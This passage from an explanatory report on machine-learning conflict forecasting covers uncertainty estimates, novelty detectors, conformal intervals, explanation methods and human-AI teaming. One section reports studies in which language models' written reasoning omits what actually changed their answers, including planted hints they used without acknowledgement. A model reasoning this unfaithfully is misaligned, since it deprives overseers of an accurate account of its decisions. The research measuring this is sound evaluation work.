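p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

If p is each model's forecast probability, the average of p(1 − p) measures chance, and the variance of p, which measures the models' disagreement, is a proxy for ignorance. When every model gives 50 percent, the total uncertainty is 0.25, all of it from chance. When half the models give 10 percent and half give 90 percent, the combined forecast is still 50 percent and the total is still 0.25, but 0.09 comes from chance and 0.16 from ignorance.

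How much uncertainty is attributed to chance rather than ignorance depends on what data the models have. In the example where an opponent is either bluffing or intends to fight, models given only troop numbers would all estimate 10 percent after thousands of build-ups. They would attribute nearly all the uncertainty to chance, even though a well-placed spy could remove most of it. Mittermaier and colleagues suspect that some of the apparent randomness of real conflict is also missing information about the motives of key actors. They therefore estimate one overall distribution of deaths and don't try to estimate how much of its spread comes from ignorance.

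As familiar data accumulate, a model's uncertainty about its own weights shrinks towards zero, but novel inputs can still turn up. Low uncertainty of this kind therefore doesn't show that an input is familiar. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on planes, dogs and trucks, a detector based on this uncertainty got worse at spotting novel inputs as the training set grew.

### Distance from past cases

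Another method ignores the forecast and measures how far the new case lies from the old ones. With a single measurement, this is simply a number of standard deviations. If past build-ups averaged 20,000 troops with a standard deviation of 8,000, one of 190,000 is 21 standard deviations out, and any sensible alarm would go off. With many measurements, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

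Here x is the new case, μ is the average of the past cases, and Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. The builder sets a threshold, for example one that 95 percent of familiar cases fall below.

Irrelevant measurements can hide a relevant one. With 100 unrelated, normally distributed measurements, the 95 percent threshold for d² is about 124. A case that is five standard deviations out on one measurement and ordinary on the other 99 also has an average d² of 124, so the detector misses it about half the time. An analyst watching that measurement would notice the anomaly at once.

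Li, Lu and colleagues found the same problem in image models. Keeping only the features most relevant to a particular kind of novel image improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one kind made detection of other kinds worse, and nobody can choose features to suit a kind of novel image they haven't seen. The model may also lack the useful feature entirely. A network trained on planes, cats and trucks scored 0.537 at flagging dogs, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, because its training task didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

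### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, often five copies of one network that start from different random weights. Training makes the copies agree on inputs close to past cases, but nothing makes them agree on inputs far from those cases. A wide spread among their forecasts is therefore a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. In the earlier example, the gap between the regression and the decision tree at 190,000 troops would have been a very good warning.

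The method fails when the members extrapolate the same way. Two decision trees trained on those build-ups would both have given about 12 percent at 190,000 troops. Models of different kinds are less likely to share such a mistake, but they still learn from the same history.

### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction puts an interval around any model's forecast. The builder holds back some past cases, runs the model on them and sorts the errors by size. With 99 such cases, the 90th smallest error gives the half-width of a 90 percent interval. If that error is 40 deaths, a forecast of 60 deaths becomes an interval from 20 to 100.

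The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, although a bad one gets wide intervals. If the world has changed, the new error may come from a different distribution, and the guarantee no longer applies.

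Even when conformal prediction works, its coverage guarantee holds only on average across all cases. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, applied the method to one of the component models of VIEWS. The 90 percent intervals contained the true number of deaths in 92 percent of country-months overall, but in only 52 percent of those in which anyone died. Coverage was 98 percent in country-months without deaths, which raised the overall figure.

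Randahl and colleagues' remedy calibrates separately for different levels of violence. It brought coverage to about 90 percent in months with and without deaths, but widened the intervals. The main test divided the months at random, which made the test easier than real forecasting. The researchers acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold for conflict, but report that a single split by time gave similar results, with slightly low coverage in the tails.

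### Results under realistic shift

The most thorough recent test comes from engineering. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven datasets. In the hard condition, the methods had to forecast cases with little or no precedent in the training data, such as the strength of concrete older than any in the data, or a power station's output in hotter weather. A milder condition kept some overlap between old and new cases. Every method aimed to cover 95 percent of outcomes. Six of them did as follows:

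| Method | Familiar cases | Mild shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Gaussian process (intervals widen with distance from the data) | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| NGBoost (decision trees that output a distribution) | 88% | 81% | 40% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Conformal prediction on a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 88% |

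The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 under hard shift, but they didn't widen enough, so they were more useful for ranking cases by risk than as literal ranges. Gaussian processes covered more outcomes, partly because their intervals were very wide. On data from naval engines, one version covered every outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Intervals that wide are of little use to a forecaster.

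NGBoost did worst under hard shift. It models randomness in outcomes but not uncertainty about whether the model itself is right. Mittermaier and colleagues' automatic tuning selected it for 75 percent of their region-wide models of death counts. Engineering data can't show that their conflict forecasts are equally overconfident. But the tuning relied on past data, and Lawal and colleagues found that improvements from tuning on old data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift. A defence ministry therefore can't safely choose a method for novel crises based on how well it forecasts ordinary ones.

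Weighted conformal prediction held up best because it can abstain. It gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new one, and it abstains when there are too few of these, because only an infinite interval would keep the guarantee. Under hard shift it abstained on 85 percent of cases on average, and on 98 percent in the five datasets where old and new cases didn't overlap. Lawal and colleagues regard this as the right response, and it is certainly better than giving a false number. The method can still fail when it does answer. On the concrete dataset, it answered only 3 percent of the hard-shift cases, and its intervals contained the true value in 67 percent of those.

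Small samples also cause abstention. Even without weighting, a 95 percent conformal interval needs at least 19 held-back cases to be finite. On a small dataset about yachts, the weighted method abstained on 31 percent of familiar cases. A forecaster with data on a few dozen past wars would probably get "no answer" very often, even for familiar kinds of war.

When a model abstains, a person has to make the forecast. This works for a few unusual countries a month if analysts have time to study them, but much less well if the model abstains on nearly every case in a fast-moving crisis, when staff are busiest and the commander still needs a probability.

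### Limits on any detector

Better engineering can't remove all of these failures. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no method can learn from familiar examples alone to detect every possible kind of novelty, even if novel and familiar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of past cases is consistent with many different boundaries between the familiar and the novel. Suppose past build-ups had 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 troops. Those figures can't establish whether a build-up of 25,000 is another routine exercise or a new kind of operation.

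Detection becomes possible with extra assumptions. If every novel input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a past case and flag the rest. False alarms then become rarer as past cases accumulate. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also proves several impossibility theorems and then finds practical conditions under which they don't apply. But the distance assumption suits surprise attacks poorly, because an attacker who disguises the preparations as an exercise deliberately stays close to familiar cases.

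A detector of unfamiliar inputs is even more limited when familiar signs look the same but change in meaning. If it flagged 5 percent of military build-ups as unfamiliar before the opponent decided to fight, it will still flag 5 percent afterwards.

Lawal and colleagues' data include a real change of this kind, although the inputs also appear to have shifted. In winter, the weather and the ageing of an air-quality sensor on an Italian road changed the relation between its readings and the true level of carbon monoxide. On any single measurement, at most 1.6 percent of the winter cases fell outside the earlier range. Yet from December to March, the Gaussian process's 95 percent intervals covered only 69 to 74 percent of outcomes each month. The weighted conformal method abstained on 68 percent of winter cases and covered 95 percent of the rest, so the mix of inputs had evidently shifted enough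 to cause these abstentions. An opponent could change its mind without causing even that shift in the inputs.

The remaining evidence comes from outcomes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the attack rate has risen from 10 to 60 percent. Each attack multiplies the odds that the rate has risen by six, so three attacks in a row would raise the analyst's probability to 69 percent. Three observations are few by statistical standards, but waiting for three attacks is far too slow for strategic warning.

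The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, works on these problems with the Pentagon's research office. SEI's *Out of Distribution Detection* gives the example of a surveillance system that learned to identify vehicles in the desert and mistakes civilian vehicles for military targets when used in snowy mountains. It says that probably no method will always detect an unreliable prediction, because each relies on assumptions about what is normal that are hard to verify in the field. It also warns that an adversary may design inputs to fool both the detector and the model. SEI therefore calls detection "a last line of defense", to be used alongside rigorous testing, monitors for known failures and careful analysis of the conditions the model was designed for.

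### Most alarms are false

A good detector will still raise mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 100 is novel, and a detector catches 95 percent of novel inputs but also flags 5 percent of familiar ones. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 novel ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The share of alarms that are right is

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

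If only 1 input in 1,000 is novel, the share of alarms that are right falls to about 2 percent. For half the alarms to be right at the original rate of novel inputs, the detector could flag no more than about 1 percent of familiar inputs. This detector is much better than the confidence scores that Li, Lu and colleagues tested, which caught less than 40 percent of novel images at the same false-alarm rate. With those scores, fewer than 8 percent of alarms would be right at the original rate of novel inputs.

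Whether this is tolerable depends on the number of forecasts. With monthly forecasts for 150 countries, the detector would raise about nine alarms a month, one or two of them correct, and a small team could investigate them all. With the 13,110 local cells that VIEWS covers, it would raise about 770 a month, too many to examine properly. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload but miss more novel cases. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the general point that a system isn't very useful if it signals uncertainty too often or doesn't signal it when about to fail.

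If this detector catches 95 percent of novel inputs, only about 1 in 1,900 unflagged inputs would be novel. But that catch rate has to come from tests on kinds of novelty that the testers thought to include, and the rate for a truly new form of attack could be far lower.

### Language models' stated confidence

Language models can state how sure they are in words or numbers, and their confidence falls on harder questions, though often not by enough. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence in their preferred answers was 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time. In one set of questions, the models were told only a person's sex and current age, and had to guess the person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of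 years. On the hardest of these questions, average confidence was 34.2 percent, while the true chance was 9.6 percent.

The confidence of models that reason at length before answering was much closer to their accuracy. Across all the life-span questions, their average confidence was 53.5 percent and their average chance of being right was 54.2 percent, compared with 66.5 and 52.8 percent for the other models. This is encouraging, since the best current forecasting systems also reason at length. But life spans are a familiar subject with published tables, so the test shows how confidence responds to difficulty rather than to unfamiliarity.

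A model's stated confidence also depends on factors unrelated to whether its answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that six openly available models gave up to 26 percent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining, so it is an easy precaution. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the model tended to give the same partial solution higher confidence when additional context accompanied it. Forecasting tools may have the same effect because they supply large amounts of context in the form of news articles.

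Developers can instead train a separate program to judge whether a model's answer is right. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that such programs can improve calibration on the kind of task they were trained on, but that the gains don't reliably carry over to other kinds. Developers may therefore also need a way to detect inputs that are unfamiliar to the separate program.

None of these studies measured models' confidence on unfamiliar wars, and a forecast probability alone wouldn't reveal it. A forecaster who can't interpret a strange situation should often fall back on the base rate, which is very low for a new war. A forecast of 2 percent may therefore reflect good evidence of peace or no useful evidence at all. An analyst could separately ask the model how far one more report might move its forecast, but somebody would first have to test whether its answers are reliable.

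## Why do explanations often fail to reveal these errors?

Since detectors miss many novel cases, an analyst may prefer to examine the reasons behind a forecast. Suppose a model gives a large autumn build-up a 6 percent chance of ending in an attack. If the analyst could see that the figure is low because earlier autumn build-ups were exercises, they could ask whether this one is too. Explanation methods report which inputs or reasons led a model to its output. They can sometimes identify the assumption to check, but they can't establish whether it still holds, and in experiments people often miss errors that an explanation displays.

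Some models are simple enough that an analyst can work out any forecast by hand, such as a logistic regression with three inputs or a short list of rules. Neural networks and forests of several hundred decision trees are too complex for this, so developers use a separate program to explain each forecast afterwards. This adds a risk, because the explanation simplifies the model and may describe it incorrectly.

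### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Feature attribution is among the most common kinds of after-the-fact explanation, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). It scores each input by how much it contributed to the forecast. One version, the Shapley value method, starts from a comparison case, changes the inputs one at a time until they match the actual case, and records how far the forecast moves at each step. Each input's score is the average movement it causes across every possible order of changes.

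Take a model trained on a border where the neighbour holds exercises every autumn. It has two inputs and gives these chances of attack:

| | Other seasons | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Few troops | 2% | 2% |
| Many troops | 30% | 6% |

The forecast is 6 percent for the actual case, many troops in autumn, and 2 percent for the comparison case, few troops in another season. If the troops change first, the forecast rises by 28 points, and changing the season then lowers it by 24. If the season changes first, the forecast stays at 2 percent, and changing the troops then adds 4 points. Averaged over the two orders, the troops score +16 and the season −12, which add up to the 4-point difference. Ten inputs can be changed in about 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

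This explanation is correct about the model, and it looks sensible because a large force is alarming, but less so during exercise season. Suppose the neighbour decides to attack under cover of this year's exercise, and the true chance becomes 60 percent. The forecast is still 6 percent and the scores are still +16 and −12, because the calculation uses only the model and its inputs, and neither has changed. The scores show which inputs mattered to the model, but not whether those inputs still matter in the world.

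The season's score of −12 could still help an analyst who has heard that the neighbour cancelled this year's exercise, because it shows how much the forecast depends on the season. But a different comparison case can remove that clue. If the software compares the build-up with the previous month, which was also in autumn but had few troops, the troops score +4 and the season scores zero. Both explanations are correct, but the second does not show that autumn lowers the predicted risk. Neither can score a factor the model has no data on, such as the opponent's intention.

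Some explanations reveal little even about the model. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Software marked the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the parts that counted as evidence for "transverse flute", and the marked areas were very similar.

### Tests with people

In an early test, most explanations failed to make people reject a model that relied on an accidental correlation, even when the researchers had warned them to look for one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The median ratings for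 models that relied on an accidental signal were:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Important pixels highlighted | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people less willing to recommend the flawed models, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and only the warned group with concept scores clearly rejected them. Concept scores also require somebody to name the concept first, so they can't reveal a correlation that nobody suspects. Among people who weren't warned, showing influential training images also lowered the median rating for sound models to 3, which looks more like general doubt than detection of a flaw. In separate measurements, the pixel methods tended to highlight an artefact even when the model didn't rely on it.

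These were image tasks, and the methods are now fairly old. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure whether an explanation method can detect unknown accidental correlations, and concludes, more optimistically, that some methods may be effective. But a method that exposes a flaw is only useful if people act on what they see.

A later medical experiment suggests that explanations often fail to reveal a model's errors. A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with the help of AI predictions, some of them systematically biased. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians received explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging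 bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The flaw was visible in the explanations, which explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Explanations help more when the AI is sound. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7 percent accuracy with explanations and 79.9 percent with the AI's predictions alone, although 20 of them got worse. Other studies found no significant gain from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes 35 neurosurgeons who improved from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI and reached only 88.5 percent with explanations added. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence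 in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations raised doctors' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. Doctors also have an advantage over forecasters because they can compare an explanation with the scan in front of them.

In a preregistered experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce that reliance, so people may find a wrong forecast hardest to reject when its explanation is fluent and consistent. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not check the answers, just as an analyst cannot check a forecast before an attack. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Only a "dual explanation"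 helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied how much extra material accompanied an explanation, in one condition by adding accuracy statistics, and found that such material led people to support a biased model without justification. A vendor could similarly win support for a conflict model that always forecasts peace by truthfully advertising that it is 99.5 percent accurate.

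### Language models' written reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning in prose, which makes its forecasts look easier to check than those of a neural network trained on conflict data. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They commonly test this by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning accounts for any change in the answer.

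Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran this test on a small language model trained for forecasting. They removed one news article at a time from its prompts. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23 percent) the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. An analyst reading the reasoning would have had no sign that the missing article mattered. The true rate may be lower, because each forecast averaged only three runs, so some of the shifts could be chance.

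The model cited false evidence much more openly. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article, the model adopted the article's claim and cited it on 81 percent of 489 questions, and adopted it without mention on only 2.5 percent. These citations make its answers easier to check, but the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence, which makes the forecasts less accurate. An opponent could shift the forecast by planting a story about a routine exercise, though an analyst would probably see the story cited and could investigate its source.

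A model may also settle on its answer before it reasons, so its reasoning may explain little about how it reached that answer. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning. On 67 percent of test questions, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence hardly differed. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. The best forecasting systems are far larger and search repeatedly for news, so reasoning may well do more for them.

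Other researchers plant a hint that points to a wrong answer and count how often the model's reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models and found an average rate of 69.7 percent, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same responses gave an average of 82.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 also had a higher rate in Young's test than in Chen's, at 74.8 percent, probably in part because the hints were more explicit.

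How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79 percent of cases, a professor's opinion in 54 percent, and their own supposed earlier answer in 36 percent. A general who mentions a personal view when asking for a forecast might therefore sway the result without the model acknowledging it in its reasoning. People who read only the final answer would miss even more, since by a rough keyword count the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers.

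However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For example, a hint might prompt the model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it, which it then reports accurately.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this problem by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their measure is

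gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts correctly 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent when other language models were the observers. Models' explanations of their own answers were also more useful than explanations written by stronger models. These results are fairly strong evidence that written explanations contain real information.

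But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of four women and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it intervened. The similar cases in these tests also came from the same datasets as the originals and differed in at most two features, so the gains may not carry over to a situation unlike any in the data. On tables, the format of most conflict data, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) found a substantial mismatch among the rules models described, their predictions and the true pattern.

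Tools that read a model's internal activity are an alternative to relying on its written explanations, but the three tested by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) in *Would this change your answer?* were no more useful than reading the conversation. Another language model used the tools to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the first model's behaviour. Making the edit and running the model again gives the answer directly. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, and renaming two parameters cut this to 1 in 30.

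An analyst can do the same with a forecast, for instance by changing "October" to "April" in the prompt and checking whether the predicted chance of attack jumps. This takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its forecast. But the analyst still has to think of the right edit, and the result, like the −12, shows only that the model relies on the season.

### Should armed forces insist on explanations?

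Wood argues that explainability is overvalued in the military. Explanations help the engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes, but are much less useful to the people who use it in combat. An explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out subtle factors that affected the decision. Wood also worries that explainability could become a "check box", leading commanders to give a system to poorly trained users because it appears explainable.

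Wood thinks users instead need long experience with a particular system. A dog handler can't read the dog's mind but learns when it will behave unpredictably, often from cues the handler couldn't put into words. Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor teamwork between people and machines, which an explanation would not have fixed.

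Wood writes about weapons, and the argument only partly applies to strategic warning. The point about false assurance applies well, and the experiments on trust support it. The point about time is weaker because an analyst often has days to study a warning, much as an engineer would when investigating a fault. Wood's alternative, relying on experience with the system, also works less well. A handler sees a dog's behaviour every day, but an analyst might see how a model performs before a surprise attack only once in a career, and experience of its ordinary forecasts may be a poor guide to how it behaves then.

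Tshilidzi Marwala makes the case for explanations in United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026). He argues that governments can't challenge or audit a conflict warning without knowing what it is based on, and that officials who act on a warning they can't examine are handing over their judgement. If the warning shows where the evidence is weakest and which assumptions it depends on, they have something to dispute. This seems right about accountability, since a minister who orders a mobilisation has to defend it to parliament and allies, and a model's 70 percent estimate is a weak defence. But Marwala offers no evidence that explanations also help officials tell when a forecast is wrong.

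### Readable models

Marwala proposes using models made of readable rules, alone or alongside more complex ones. One of the proposed methods, rough sets, sorts cases into those where the outcome is certain, those where it is possible, and those where it can't be determined from past data. In a combined system, a readable model would explain the risks that a complex model finds. This works only when the two models agree. For example, rules that imply a 5 percent risk can't explain a complex model's forecast of 40 percent.

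Simple models may lose little accuracy when forecasts use only tables of past events. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which simple models matched complex ones. None of those results is specific to conflict, but Conflictology, which anyone can check by looking up 12 monthly death counts, was leading the VIEWS challenge in February 2025. Nemkova's logistic regression also beat two older language models, though it had better data. Simple models probably lose much more accuracy when the important evidence is in the news. A short formula can't process 158 articles about an American build-up near Iran, and the language models that did so gave a good warning.

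Readable rules are most useful before a crisis. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes a rule-based model which learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern held in the data only because doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A doctor who reads the rule can see that it would fail if hospitals used it to give those patients less care. Similarly, an analyst who reads a model's rule in July that autumn military build-ups are harmless has time to consider how an enemy could exploit it.

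A rough-set model's rules are easy to read, but they don't change when the opponent does. If every past autumn build-up was an exercise, the model would put the next one among the certain cases and forecast peace, even if the opponent was preparing to attack.

A readable model doesn't necessarily help people notice an unusual case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula's weights. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout.

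The participants were members of the public, and trained analysts might do better. Two changes to the procedure helped, and a warning centre could copy both. When the researchers flagged the unusual apartments as outliers, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared, which suggests that pairing a readable model with a detector of novel inputs could help. People who could see the weights also corrected the formula's mistakes better in an experiment where everyone made their own estimates before seeing the model.

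## Do people and machines forecast better together?

People usually forecast better with a machine's help than without it, but the team often does worse than the better of the two alone. Detectors and explanations miss many of a machine's mistakes, so an armed force might hope that an analyst's own forecast would cancel some of them. When a team is more accurate than either the people or the machine alone, researchers call this complementarity. A less accurate partner can help achieve it, as long as its mistakes differ from the other's and somebody combines the two forecasts sensibly.

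### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a large test of whether people and machines forecast better together. From April to November 2019, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions on subjects that included battle deaths, elections, flu cases and the price of petrol in Nairobi. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system entered in the test. About half of the people used SAGE, and the rest used a separate platform without machine forecasts.

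SAGE showed some of its users a machine forecast beside the question, and they could follow it or ignore it. It then combined everybody's forecasts with the machine's own. On each question it kept only the most recent 40 percent of human forecasts, and it gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps, or wrote longer explanations. In the best-performing version, one machine forecast counted as much as eight average people on questions with a matching data series, and as much as four on the rest, so the machine forecast dominated the combined forecast when few people had answered.

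The machines were mostly time-series models such as ARIMA. The competition took place before language models could forecast usefully. SAGE could show its users charts and machine forecasts for only 177 of the 398 questions, and its tools for the other questions either covered very few of them or performed poorly.

The best version of SAGE had a Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best method that used only the separate group's forecasts. These scores run from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions they are twice what they would be on the scale used so far. The improvement is about 10 percent, or an eighth of a standard deviation.

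Most of that improvement came before any machine forecasts were added. When Benjamin and colleagues applied SAGE's way of combining human forecasts to the separate group alone, they got 31 percent of the improvement. Including the forecasts of SAGE's own users brought this to 97 percent, and adding the machine forecasts supplied the last 3 percent. The winning hybrid had about twice as many people as the baseline, which may explain much of its lead. The machine forecasts could also have helped indirectly, since many of SAGE's users had seen them.

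A narrower analysis covered questions for which a strong machine model was available. The combined forecasts of groups who could see machine forecasts had Brier scores 6 percent better than those of groups who couldn't. Adding the machine's forecast at the end improved scores by another 2 or 3 percent. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself.

The scores of individual users suggest who benefited. In the table below, Benjamin and colleagues have adjusted each score for the difficulty of the question, and lower is better:

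| What forecasters saw | Average | Median | Best quarter scored below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate platform, no charts or machine forecasts | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts of past data and news articles | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| The same, plus machine forecasts | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| The same, plus models they could adjust | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The typical person on the separate platform did slightly better than the typical SAGE user, with or without machine forecasts. People with machine forecasts did better only among the best quarter. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the forecasts helped skilled people, who knew when to use them, but not average people. That is plausible, but scores were also more spread out in the group that first received machine forecasts than in any other, and a wider spread can improve the best quarter's score even if nobody has become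 more skilled. The adjustable models made little difference, perhaps because people rarely adjusted them.

The competition did produce one encouraging sign that people and machines could complement each other. The best time-series model was more accurate than the average person and only slightly less accurate than the best combination of human forecasts. Yet the two did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores across questions. Ideally, SAGE would have sent each question to whichever was likely to do better. But the researchers found no clear relationship between a question's features and which forecaster would do better, and a model trained late in the season to predict this was only slightly informative.

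The machines were more useful for saving labour. When the researchers deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen people, accuracy fell less if the pool still included machine forecasts. An intelligence service that wants monthly forecasts on hundreds of questions might value the saved labour more than a small gain in accuracy.

More complicated ways of combining forecasts don't necessarily do better. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which won an earlier IARPA tournament. Martin compared a weighted average of the crowd's forecasts, pushed away from 50 percent, with machine-learning models that start from one person's forecast. The average scored 0.985 on ROC-AUC, where 1 is perfect, and the best model scored 0.940. The crowd average had an advantage, because the models were given only how far a person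 was from the average and not in which direction. Still, a ministry should probably try a good average of its analysts' forecasts before it buys anything more elaborate.

### Teams against the better partner

IARPA's competition compared a hybrid with people alone, but complementarity requires the team to beat the machine as well. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better partner, whether person or machine, working alone. The differences were 0.64 and 0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 6.4 points more than people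 alone and 2.3 points less than the better partner.

The result depended heavily on which partner was better and on the kind of task:

| Results included | Team compared with the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
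| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. One set of experiments illustrates this with two tasks on which the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

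Judging a team against the better of its two partners is a little harsh. The researchers pick the better partner after seeing the scores, and the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to be partly due to luck. An organisation that has to choose between an analyst and a machine in advance may choose wrongly, so a team that does slightly worse than the better partner could still be a sensible choice. This is especially true in a novel crisis, when nobody knows whether the analyst or the machine will do better.

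Results also varied widely between experiments, and chance explains little of that variation, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and machines in advance. Their four results averaged 0.22, but with so few results the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

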